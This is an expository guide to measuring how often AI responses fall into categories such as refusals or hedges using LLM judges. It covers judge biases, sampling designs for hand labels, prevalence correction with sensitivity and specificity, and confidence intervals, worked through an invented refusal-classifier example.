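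Several studies have found that LLM judges mark down hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content, then asked judges whether each answer was correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of correct GPT-4 answers in their original form and 47.8% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged. Across all 1,000 answers, 84.4% of which were correct, its acceptance rate fell from about 88% to 42%. For the much larger Llama-3-70B, the acceptance rate on correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges showed no such bias.

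Those models are old and current ones may do better, but the problem was still present a year later. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident answers with equivalent content 3.276. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a benchmark for the same bias, with confident wrong answers and tentative right ones.

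All three studies asked judges to grade quality or correctness, not to detect hedges. A judge could give hedged answers lower grades and still recognise every hedge. The bias matters most when an auditor also uses a judge to decide which answers are correct, for example to check whether a model hedges on the questions it gets wrong. The judge would then mark some correct answers wrong because they were hedged, which would make the hedging look better justified than it was.

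For detection, the wording of the prompt is a more direct source of error. A prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) has the judge label a response "hedged" if it includes opposing arguments, uncertainty or caveats, and "not hedged" if it takes a clear position "without significant hedging". A firm answer with one small caveat fits both descriptions. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), which examines answers to questions about human rights, adds categories for near misses, such as a response that mentions an opposing view only to refute it, and counts them as not hedging. The paper reports that the extra categories reduced false positives, presumably because the judge no longer had to force such responses into a hedging category.

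**Length and style.** *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges prefer longer answers and are swayed by fake references and rich formatting. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges resisted such biases better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Most of this research concerns which of two answers a judge prefers. Bias towards the first answer can't affect a judge that sees one response at a time, but length still might. A long response has more room for a stray caveat that a judge could mistake for a hedge, or for a refusal that it could overlook. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses would show whether this happens.

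**Stances.** LLM judges can also miss neutral responses. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) checked 102 responses that a simple two-way measure had counted as endorsing an action. Human coders disagreed with that label for 39 of them (38.2%), and 25 of those 39 opposed the action. An LLM judge tried in place of the measure merged the categories for abstaining, and the newer GPT-5 mini reduced every response to a yes or no. A judge like that would label few responses neutral, however many the dataset contained.

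Correlation between raters can hide a bias they share. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges rate the stance of 200 responses. The correlation averaged 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of judges. If every judge rated every response one point too favourably, those correlations would stay the same, but more responses would be counted as favourable.

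**Missing labels and repeated runs.** When a judge declines to label some items, as in *SomaliBench Eval*, people have to label them instead.

Running a judge twice and combining the results creates a new classifier with its own error rates. The invented refusal classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. If an auditor ran it twice and counted a response as a refusal when either run flagged it, and the two runs made independent errors, sensitivity would rise to 0.99 (1 − 0.10²) and specificity would fall to 0.941 (0.97²). The flagged share would rise from 6.0% to 9.1%, further from the true 3.45%. Counting only the responses flagged by both runs would give 2.9%.

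Repeated runs of a judge aren't independent, since it will probably repeat many of its mistakes on the same text. A different judge may not help much either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* cites a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors of a judge called JEV. The auditor should therefore measure the combined rule's error rates directly.

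### Choosing by Youden's J

The either-run rule makes the raw count less accurate but, under the independence assumption, raises Youden's J from 0.87 to 0.93. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on how the auditor plans to use the count.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges in the same order. They want to compare how often different models show a behaviour. The difference between two models' flagged shares is the true difference multiplied by J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of it. If the share of refusals in the test set changes but the judge's error rates don't, J stays the same, while accuracy, precision, F-measure and κ all change.

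They tested the recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true rates ranged from 1% to 50%. In 75.2% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, the usual form of F-measure. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate at random from 0 to 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. An auditor usually chooses among judges that are all fairly good, so the advantage of balanced accuracy might be smaller in practice.

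The argument doesn't extend to raw counts, as an example from Collot and colleagues shows. In a test set of 1,000 responses with 83 violations, they prefer judge A, with a J of 0.61, to judge B, with a J of 0.49. But judge A flags 196 responses and judge B flags 116, so A's raw count is much further from the true count.

But J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, even though they affect the count very unequally when a category is rare. In the refusal example, there are 28 non-refusals for every refusal, so losing one point of specificity changes the flagged share 28 times as much as losing one point of sensitivity, though both lower J by 0.01. Two hypothetical judges could each have a J of 0.85 and still flag very different shares of the example's responses. One with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 12.9%, while one with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity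 of 0.98 would flag 4.9%.

An auditor who plans to publish the flagged share uncorrected should calculate the share each candidate would flag over the plausible range of true rates, and choose the one with the smallest errors. If the auditor plans to correct the count, J is a sensible first criterion, because a low J magnifies the sampling error in the corrected rate. Between judges with a similar J, the one with the higher specificity is usually better for a rare category. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the separate error rates, and they note that J can't be used to detect whether a judge is more lenient towards some models' outputs than others. J also isn't a reliable measure of changes in strictness. When hedging halved the share of answers that Llama-3-8B accepted, its J fell only from 0.42 to 0.35.

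Labels used to choose a judge can't also give a fair measure of its errors. If an auditor rewrites a prompt until it matches 200 hand-labelled responses and then reports the error rates from the same 200, the rates will look lower than they are, because the prompt has been fitted to those responses. Collot and colleagues make the same point about tuning a classifier's threshold, and call for separate labelled data. With only 1,000 hand labels, it makes sense to compare a few candidates on a small set and keep most of the labels for measuring the errors of the one chosen.

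## Drawing the hand-labelled sample

The auditor of the invented dataset can label only 1,000 responses by hand, and how the auditor chooses them determines what the labels can measure. The usual options are a simple random sample, a sample enriched with known refusals, and separate random samples of the responses the classifier flagged and those it didn't.

### Three designs

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection. A sample of 1,000 from the example would contain about 34 refusals, and the classifier would flag about 60 responses. The share of refusals in the sample estimates the prevalence directly, and we can use the same labels to estimate the classifier's sensitivity, specificity and precision. But the sensitivity estimate depends on only about 34 refusals, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

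An enriched sample includes extra known refusals, for example 500 refusals and 500 other responses. The auditor can estimate sensitivity from the refusals and specificity from the other responses. Unlike these two rates, precision depends on the mix the auditor chose. The classifier would flag about 450 of the refusals and 15 of the others, so 97% of its flags in the sample would be correct, compared with 52% in the dataset. Because the auditor set the share of refusals at 50%, estimating prevalence requires an adjusted count, which combines sensitivity and specificity with the share of the whole dataset that the classifier flags.

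In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) used an enriched design on two collections of reviews that were about 94% positive. They drew 250 labelled reviews, half from each class. They state that the design requires the classifier's scores within each true class to have the same distribution in the labelled set as in the data being counted. The way an auditor finds the known refusals can easily break this assumption. If the auditor searches for stock phrases, the refusals found will be unusually easy to detect, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. If they come from the classifier's own flags, the measured sensitivity will be 100% regardless of the true figure. Reading random responses avoids both problems, but finding 500 refusals that way would take about 14,500 labels.

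To draw a split sample, the auditor runs the classifier on the whole dataset, then draws one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026), a study of gaps in software tests, divided 100 hand labels this way. People confirmed 48 of the 50 items its LLM judge had called valid.

With 1,000 labels, the three designs would estimate these quantities in the refusal example with roughly these margins, in percentage points:

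| Quantity | Random | Enriched, 500 and 500 | Split, 500 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | ±1.1 | ±1.7, by adjusted count | ±0.56 |
| Sensitivity | ±10 | ±2.6 | poorly (about 70% to 99%) |
| Specificity | ±1.1 | ±1.5 | ±0.3 |
| Precision | ±13 | not from the sample alone | ±4.4 |

### Working out the split estimate

The split sample gives the precision and the miss rate, meaning the share of unflagged responses that are really refusals. Weighting each by the size of its group gives the prevalence:

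θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × miss rate

In the example, about 259 of the 500 flagged responses and about 2 of the 500 unflagged ones would be refusals. The expected estimate is 0.06 × 0.517 + 0.94 × 0.0037, or 3.45%. The squared standard error is the sum over the two groups of the group's squared weight times r(1 − r)/500, where r is the share of refusals in the group. This gives a margin of ±0.56 points, half that of a simple random sample of the same size.

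A bad classifier doesn't bias this estimate, because the classifier only sorts items into groups and people label the sampled items. If the flags were useless, both groups would contain the same share of refusals and splitting them wouldn't make the estimate more precise, but it would still be right on average. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend sampling by classifier output to measure how much prohibited content a platform catches, since reading random posts would be very expensive.

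Some labels affect the estimate much more than others, though. Each refusal found among the flagged responses adds 0.012 points to the estimate, while each one found among the unflagged responses adds 0.19. One mistaken label in the unflagged group therefore changes the estimate about as much as 16 in the flagged group. It makes sense to mix the two groups, hide the flags from the labellers, and have a second person read all the unflagged responses.

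The ±0.56 margin also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of misses is about two. There is a 16% chance that the 500 unflagged responses contain no refusals at all. The formula would then set the miss rate to exactly zero and typically give an interval of 2.8% to 3.4%, which excludes the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The same problem arises here despite the 500 labels in each group, because the uncertainty depends mostly on the two or so misses expected among the unflagged responses.

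An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, handles small counts properly. For 2 refusals in 500, it runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. Calculating a 97.5% exact interval for each group, then adding the weighted lower ends and the weighted upper ends separately, gives a simple and cautious interval for the prevalence. With 259 refusals in one group and 2 in the other, this interval is about 2.8% to 4.9%. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the sample is consistent with a larger number of misses.

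Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, ran into this problem with real data. They wanted to know how many of the nearly 1.5 million police reports filed in Sweden in 2022 described hate crimes, which make up about 0.4% of reports. One of them read 100 reports that their classifier had flagged and 100 that it hadn't, and found 60 hate crimes in the flagged group and none in the other. That gave an estimate of 4,618 hate crimes with a standard error of 263. A different sample of 200, weighted towards reports with high classifier scores, gave 6,051 with a standard error of 548.

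The first standard error is too small because it leaves out the uncertainty from the unflagged reports. A single hate crime among the 100 unflagged reports would have added about 14,600 to the estimate. When Waldetoft and colleagues simulated the design on data with a known total, many samples contained no positives in the unflagged group, and the estimates fell into two clusters. The higher cluster came from samples with at least one positive in that group.

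### How many labels a target takes

The table below shows how many labels each design would need to estimate the example's prevalence to within half a percentage point, under the normal approximation.

| Design | Margin with 1,000 labels | Labels needed for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±1.13 | 5,100 |
| Enriched, half refusals | ±1.66 | 11,100 |
| Enriched, 104 refusals per 1,000 | ±1.26 | 6,400 |
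| Split, 60 flagged per 1,000 | ±0.84 | 2,800 |
| Split, half flagged | ±0.56 | 1,300 |

The enriched designs use the adjusted count, and its main source of error here is the estimated false-positive rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate moves the corrected prevalence by about 0.11 points. Even if the auditor knew the sensitivity exactly, estimating the prevalence to within ±0.5 points would take about 5,500 labelled non-refusals.

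The row with 104 refusals follows a rule from Lee and colleagues for dividing labels between the two true classes. Writing m₁ for the number of refusals and m₀ for the number of non-refusals, the rule is

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁, where κ = (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)

In the example, κ is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, so the sample should have about 8.6 non-refusals for each refusal, or 896 non-refusals and 104 refusals. The error rates aren't known in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about 10 labels from each class. They add one correct and one incorrect result to each class so that no estimated error rate is zero, and then calculate the allocation. If the classifier flagged 9 of the 10 pilot refusals and none of the 10 pilot non-refusals, the allocation would be 917 non-refusals and 83 refusals.

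The choice between these allocations makes little difference to the margin of error. The rule is an approximation for classifiers with low error rates. Minimising the variance exactly would give 59 refusals and 941 non-refusals, but all three allocations have margins of about ±1.25, as does the mix of 34 and 966 that a simple random sample provides. For a single count of a rare category, the auditor has little reason to seek out extra refusals. They are more useful when the auditor wants a good estimate of sensitivity for later use on datasets where refusals are common.

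The adjusted count in these examples is also less precise than an estimate from reading 1,000 random responses without using the classifier. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven LLM judges they checked on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people vote for the better of two responses. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the adjusted count the more precise of the two.

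Neyman allocation, the classic rule for a split sample, assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, so large or mixed groups get more. With the example's true values, the rule would give 345 flagged and 655 unflagged responses and a margin of ±0.54, barely better than an even split. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal allocation helps most when, among other conditions, the judge is much more reliable in some groups than in others.

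The standard deviations have to be estimated, and a small pilot estimates them poorly when the miss rate is tiny. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a pilot of 10 items per group, then adds half a success and half a failure to each group's counts so that a group with no hits doesn't appear to have zero variance. If the pilot in the refusal example found 5 refusals among the flagged responses and none among the unflagged, this method would estimate the miss rate at 4.5% instead of 0.37%. It would then allocate about 860 of the 1,000 labels to unflagged responses, giving a margin of ±0.63. That margin is slightly worse than the even split's, but the allocation gives more protection against unexpected misses.

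Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such methods on human judgments of model responses, including those from 19 question-answering systems. As a starting default, they recommend sorting items into bins by classifier score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size. Labelling more items where the scores implied more uncertainty halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another, where the automatic judge was confident about a group of responses whose human labels were mixed. When the researchers used a pilot to set the allocation and then pooled its labels with the rest, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 75% of the time, because the pilot labels had influenced their own weights.

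Proportional sampling is a safe default, but it needs many labels to estimate a rare category precisely. In the example, it would put only 60 of the 1,000 labels in the flagged group, which contains 90% of the refusals. Deciding in advance to split the labels evenly between the flagged and unflagged groups gives a narrower interval and needs no pilot.

### Rare categories and missed positives

Reading only what the classifier flags saves labels, but it can hide most of what the classifier misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated check that decides whether each conversation passed. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The "one in five" comes from other evidence, in which the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch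 and about 18% when batches were pooled.

The LLM judge inside the system had flagged many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described problems with confirming an order or tracking the cart. But its rubric had no category for these problems, so it scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The final check didn't use the rubric scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond, or broke a hard-coded rule. An auditor could make the same mistake with a refusal judge by counting a field that never records partial refusals.

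If a classifier flags nothing, any correction based on the flagged share will give an adjusted count of zero or below, whatever the true rate. Only reading unflagged items can reveal what the classifier missed, and even careful readers miss things. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

The rarer the category, the more unflagged items must be read to put a useful limit on how many the classifier missed. Suppose refusals made up 0.1% of the dataset and the classifier kept its error rates. A split sample would contain about 15 refusals among 500 flagged responses and almost certainly none among 500 unflagged ones. When a sample of n items contains no hits, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), or 0.6% for 500 items. The sample would give a fairly good estimate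 of the flagged refusals, which make up 0.09% of the dataset, but it couldn't rule out a further 0.6% among the unflagged responses, six times the true overall rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 unflagged responses with no refusals.

If the classifier gives scores and not just flags, the auditor can sample more heavily where misses are most likely. In score-weighted sampling, an item's chance of selection rises with its score, and the auditor weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. Waldetoft and colleagues used this method for their estimate of 6,051, and calculated that a simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to reach the same standard error. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the method raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

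A true positive with a very low score is a danger because it is unlikely to be drawn but has an enormous weight if it is. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every score so that no item has zero chance of selection. They also warn against favouring high scores too strongly. In their simulation, weighting the draw by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but weighting it by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting it by the score itself.

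In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI applied an LLM judge to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any signs of political bias. If this is the raw share of responses the judge flagged, its false-positive rate must also be below 0.01%, because otherwise false positives alone would push the share above that figure. That limit is 300 times lower than the refusal classifier's false-positive rate in the example. Confirming it by hand would require labelling about 30,000 unbiased responses and finding that the judge flagged none of them.

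Such a low rate is possible, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics and a judge is unlikely to flag them as politically biased. False alarms could only mean that the true rate is lower than reported, but missed cases could mean that it is higher, and the small flagged share doesn't limit how many there are. If the judge caught one biased response in five, the upper limit would be 0.05% instead of 0.01%. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size or the judge's error rates.

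The figure also depends on the cut-off and the denominator. The judge scores bias from 0 to 1, and even the reference responses OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero, so counting biased responses requires a cut-off, which the post doesn't state. If, for example, 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. An auditor interested in stances would do better to sample from political conversations, where 1,000 labelled responses would include about 10 cases instead of probably none.

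### Labels that come in clusters

All these margins assume that the auditor draws responses individually from the whole dataset. Near-duplicates don't invalidate the interval in such a sample. But the interval may not hold if the auditor labels responses in groups, such as whole conversations, or takes them all from a single file or a few prompt templates. Responses in a group tend to resemble each other, so the tenth response from a template adds less information than the first from a new one.

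The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A thousand labels from 40 templates would then have an effective sample size of about 290, and the margin of ±1.13 points would grow to about ±2.1.

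The correlation can be well above 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between items in the same group to the usual variance. But these tend to be too small when there are few groups, and some benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that they gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups did well at every sample size tested. It's much easier to avoid the problem by spreading the labels over as many templates and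 sources as possible.

Enriched samples are especially prone to clustering because known refusals often come from a few sources. If 300 of 500 known refusals are copies of one stock sentence, the classifier will give all 300 the same label. The measured sensitivity will then be at least 60% if that label is correct and at most 40% if it is wrong.

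## Correcting the count with known error rates

An auditor who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can use simple algebra to calculate the true rate from the flagged share. If those error rates are exact, the correction removes the bias. In practice, auditors estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand labels, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate.

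### The adjusted count

The equation for the flagged share, p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp), can be rearranged as

p = (1 − Sp) + θJ

Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J gives the adjusted count, also called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

In the invented refusal example, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.45%. The same calculation works with counts. If none of the million responses were refusals, the classifier would still flag about 30,000 of them. It actually flags 60,000, which is 30,000 more. The probability of a flag is 0.87 higher for a refusal than for a non-refusal, so the extra flags imply 30,000 / 0.87, or about 34,483, refusals.

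Some researchers have tried to avoid the correction by training classifiers whose false positives and false negatives cancel out. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, found that this can work if the prevalence in the new data is the same or nearly the same as in the training data, but an auditor can't know in advance whether it is.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

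The adjusted count depends on three estimates: the flagged share from n responses, the specificity from m₀ hand-labelled non-refusals, and the sensitivity from m₁ hand-labelled refusals. If the three are independent, the variance of the adjusted count is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Each term is the ordinary variance of a proportion, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that proportion affects the result. With 1,000 random hand labels, the example would have about 966 non-refusals and 34 refusals:

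| Estimate | Change in θ if the estimate is one point too high | Margin from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | +1.15 points | ±0.05 points | 0.2% |
| Specificity | +1.11 points | ±1.19 points | 90% |
| Sensitivity | −0.04 points | ±0.40 points | 10% |

Together they give a margin of ±1.26 points. Almost all of it comes from uncertainty about specificity, even though the sample has 28 times as many non-refusals as refusals. If the true specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the same 6.0% flagged share would mean a refusal rate of 2.3%. A much larger error in sensitivity, 0.80 instead of 0.90, would only raise the rate to 3.9%.

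The J² in the denominator means that a weaker classifier gives a less precise estimate. As the true rate goes from 0 to 100%, the flagged share only goes from 1 − Sp to Se, a range of J. Dividing by J rescales that range to the full 0 to 100%, but it also enlarges the errors. A J of 0.87 widens the margin of error by 15%, a J of 0.5 doubles it, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by five.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports an example of this, in which two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The estimated values of J were between 0.14 and 0.46. With 41 to 49 hand labels per comparison, the 90% intervals for the adjusted win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Using the hand labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide.

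The variance formula also fails when a small sample happens to contain no errors. Suppose an auditor labels 50 refusals, of which the classifier flags 45, and 50 non-refusals, of which it flags none. A classifier with a specificity of 0.97 will flag none of 50 non-refusals about one time in five. The formula then treats the specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty, and gives an interval of roughly 6.1% to 7.3% when the true rate is 3.45%.

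Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease prevalence, which guards against this. It takes four steps:

1. Add one success and one failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity. For a 95% interval, where z = 1.96, also add z²/2 (about 1.9) of each to the counts behind the flagged share.
2. Calculate the adjusted count from these altered proportions.
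3. Move the centre of the interval by 2z² × [θ × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀], using the altered values throughout.
4. Add and subtract z times the square root of the variance, again using the altered values, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

For the sample with no false positives, this gives 0.4% to 8.7%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be much use. With larger samples, the changes make little difference. If the classifier flagged 31 of 34 refusals and 29 of 966 non-refusals, the interval would be 2.1% to 4.7%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% from the plain formula.

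### Negative estimates

The adjusted count is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the measured false-positive rate, which can easily happen by chance when the category is rare. If only 0.5% of responses were refusals, the example's classifier would flag 3.4% of the dataset. In about one audit in five, an auditor with 1,000 random labels would overestimate the false-positive rate by enough to get a negative count.

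The usual fix for a negative estimate is to report zero. Zero is closer to the truth than any negative number, but this fix has two drawbacks. The first is that it biases averages upward. Suppose an auditor checks many datasets that contain no refusals, with 1,000 new labels for each. The untruncated estimates would average about zero, but the truncated ones would average about 0.25%, because truncation removes only the negative errors.

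Truncation also hides evidence that the error rates are wrong. If the classifier flagged only 1.5% of a dataset, the adjusted estimate would be −1.7%. The flagged share would be nearly three standard errors below the measured false-positive rate of 3%, which is unlikely to happen by chance. More likely, the classifier has a lower false-positive rate on this dataset than on the labelled sample. A reader who sees only "0%" can't tell this case from one where sampling error put the estimate slightly below zero, so it's better to report the untruncated estimate as well.

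### How the correction performs in tests

Lee and colleagues first tested the corrected interval on simulated data, using a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, with 1,000 judged items and 200 hand labels split evenly between the two classes, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The interval around the raw share almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate, including in tests with other error rates and with 500 hand labels.

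An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be informative. At a true rate of 5%, the variance formula gives a margin of about ±15 points for this simulated judge.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models beats its opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the same pairs of answers that people had voted on. In each of 100 trials, they measured the judge's error rates on a random 10% of the pairs and corrected its count on the other 90%. The raw win rates were noticeably biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because the splits were random, the error rates in the two parts differed only by chance, which is the most favourable case for the method.

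The correction didn't always help to rank the models. The table shows how often each method put all six in the right order:

| Judge | Raw count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs hand-labelled | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw counts were already nearly in the right order, and correcting them with few labels added more noise than it removed bias. The same trade-off applies to a single rate. In the refusal example, the raw count is off by 2.55 points however many labels there are, while the adjusted count's standard error falls from 2.55 points at about 60 random labels to 0.64 at 1,000. (The figure of 60 is rough, since such a sample would contain only about two refusals.)

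The ranking could change only because the correction used different error rates for different models. With one shared set of rates, the adjusted count rises linearly with the flagged share, so the ranking stays the same. Sharing the rates also lets an auditor estimate the difference between two datasets more precisely than the rate in either one. If the example's classifier flags 9.0% of a second dataset, the corrected difference is 3.0 / 0.87 = 3.45 points. An error in the specificity shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount, so the difference has a margin of only about ±0.4 points, compared with ±1.26 or more for either rate alone. This requires the classifier to have the same error rates on both datasets.

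### When the correction beats hand labels alone

An auditor with m random hand labels could skip the classifier and report the share of refusals among them, which has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. The adjusted count needs a smaller variance than this to be worth using. With an unlimited number of classified responses, its first variance term disappears. A random sample has about (1 − θ)m non-refusals and θm refusals, so the rest simplifies to

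[ (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp) + θ × Se(1 − Se) ] / (mJ²)

The adjusted count is therefore at least as precise as the hand labels alone when

J² × θ(1 − θ) ≥ (1 − θ) × Sp(1 − Sp) + θ × Se(1 − Se)

In the refusal example, the left side is 0.0252 and the right side is 0.0312, so the classifier does not meet the condition. Using it gives a margin of ±1.26 points, which is wider than the ±1.13 points from the hand labels alone.

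The two sides always add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single flag. The left side is the part that comes from real differences between refusals and other responses, and the right side is the part that comes from classifier errors. The condition therefore requires at least half the variance to come from real differences, which means the squared correlation between the flags and the true labels must be at least 0.5. In the example it is 0.447.

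The example's classifier would pass on any dataset where refusals made up between 4.4% and 87.6% of the total, so it narrowly fails at 3.45%. With the same sensitivity, it would need a false-positive rate of about 2.4% instead of 3% to pass at that prevalence, and about 0.7% to pass at a prevalence of 1%. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to pass at any prevalence.

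All seven judges failed this condition on Chatbot Arena, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to meeting it. The comparisons all involved the same weak model, Alpaca-13B. Predicting which answer a user will prefer is also probably harder than recognising a refusal.

The condition assumes that the auditor can label a random sample of the dataset being counted. If the auditor has no budget for new labels but already has reliable error rates from earlier work, the adjusted count is worth using, provided those rates still apply.

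### More than two classes

Many audits need to separate refusals from hedges and plain answers. The correction then uses a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that the classifier gives each label to each true class. Here is an invented one:

| Classifier's label | True refusal | True hedge | True plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hedge | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
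| Plain answer | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

If M is this matrix, **θ** the list of true shares and **p** the list of labelled shares, then **p** = M**θ**. Multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ gives **θ** = M⁻¹**p**. In a dataset with 5% refusals, 15% hedges and 80% plain answers, this classifier would label 7.6% as refusals, 15.6% as hedges and 76.9% as plain answers, and multiplying these labelled shares by M⁻¹ would recover the true shares. With two classes, the method reduces to the adjusted count. Tasche notes that researchers already regarded the method as standard in 2002.

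The full matrix can be useful even when only the refusal rate is of interest. This classifier mistakes hedges for refusals five times as often as it mistakes plain answers for them, so its overall false-positive rate depends on the share of responses that are hedges. In the dataset above, that rate is 3.3%. If a second dataset also had 5% refusals but had 30% hedges, a two-class correction using the 3.3% figure would estimate refusals at 6.4%, while the matrix would still give 5%.

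The drawback is that a matrix for k classes has k(k − 1) probabilities to estimate, so three classes need 6 and six classes need 30. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge sorting 1,000 papers into six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with 200 hand labels. The judge assigned the middle grades too often. It put an average of 312 papers in "weak accept", where the true count was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true count was 300, the raw average was 322 and the corrected average was 280, so the error was about as large in the other direction. The correction also more than tripled the spread between runs for both grades. These are averages over only 10 runs, so the "weak reject" result may be partly chance.

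If a judge barely distinguishes two classes, their columns in the matrix are almost the same and the inverse becomes unstable, as the adjusted count does when J is near 0. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction. Merging two classes that the judge confuses would help for the same reason, if the audit doesn't require separate counts for them.

### Using scores instead of flags

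Some classifiers give each response a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Every threshold has its own sensitivity, specificity and flagged share, but with exact error rates they all lead to the same adjusted count. The precision differs, as these invented thresholds for the refusal example show:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Flagged share | Adjusted count, with 1,000 random labels |
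|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 | 10% | 0.87 | 13.0% | 3.45% ± 2.1 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 3% | 0.87 | 6.0% | 3.45% ± 1.26 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.5% | 0.595 | 2.6% | 3.45% ± 1.19 |

Picking the threshold with the highest J, a common rule, works badly for this rare category. The high threshold has a much lower J than the others but gives the narrowest margin. It misses 40% of refusals, which raises the margin due to sensitivity alone from ±0.40 to about ±0.95 points. But it makes so few false positives that the margin due to specificity alone falls from ±1.19 to about ±0.72 points, and the combined margin is slightly narrower.

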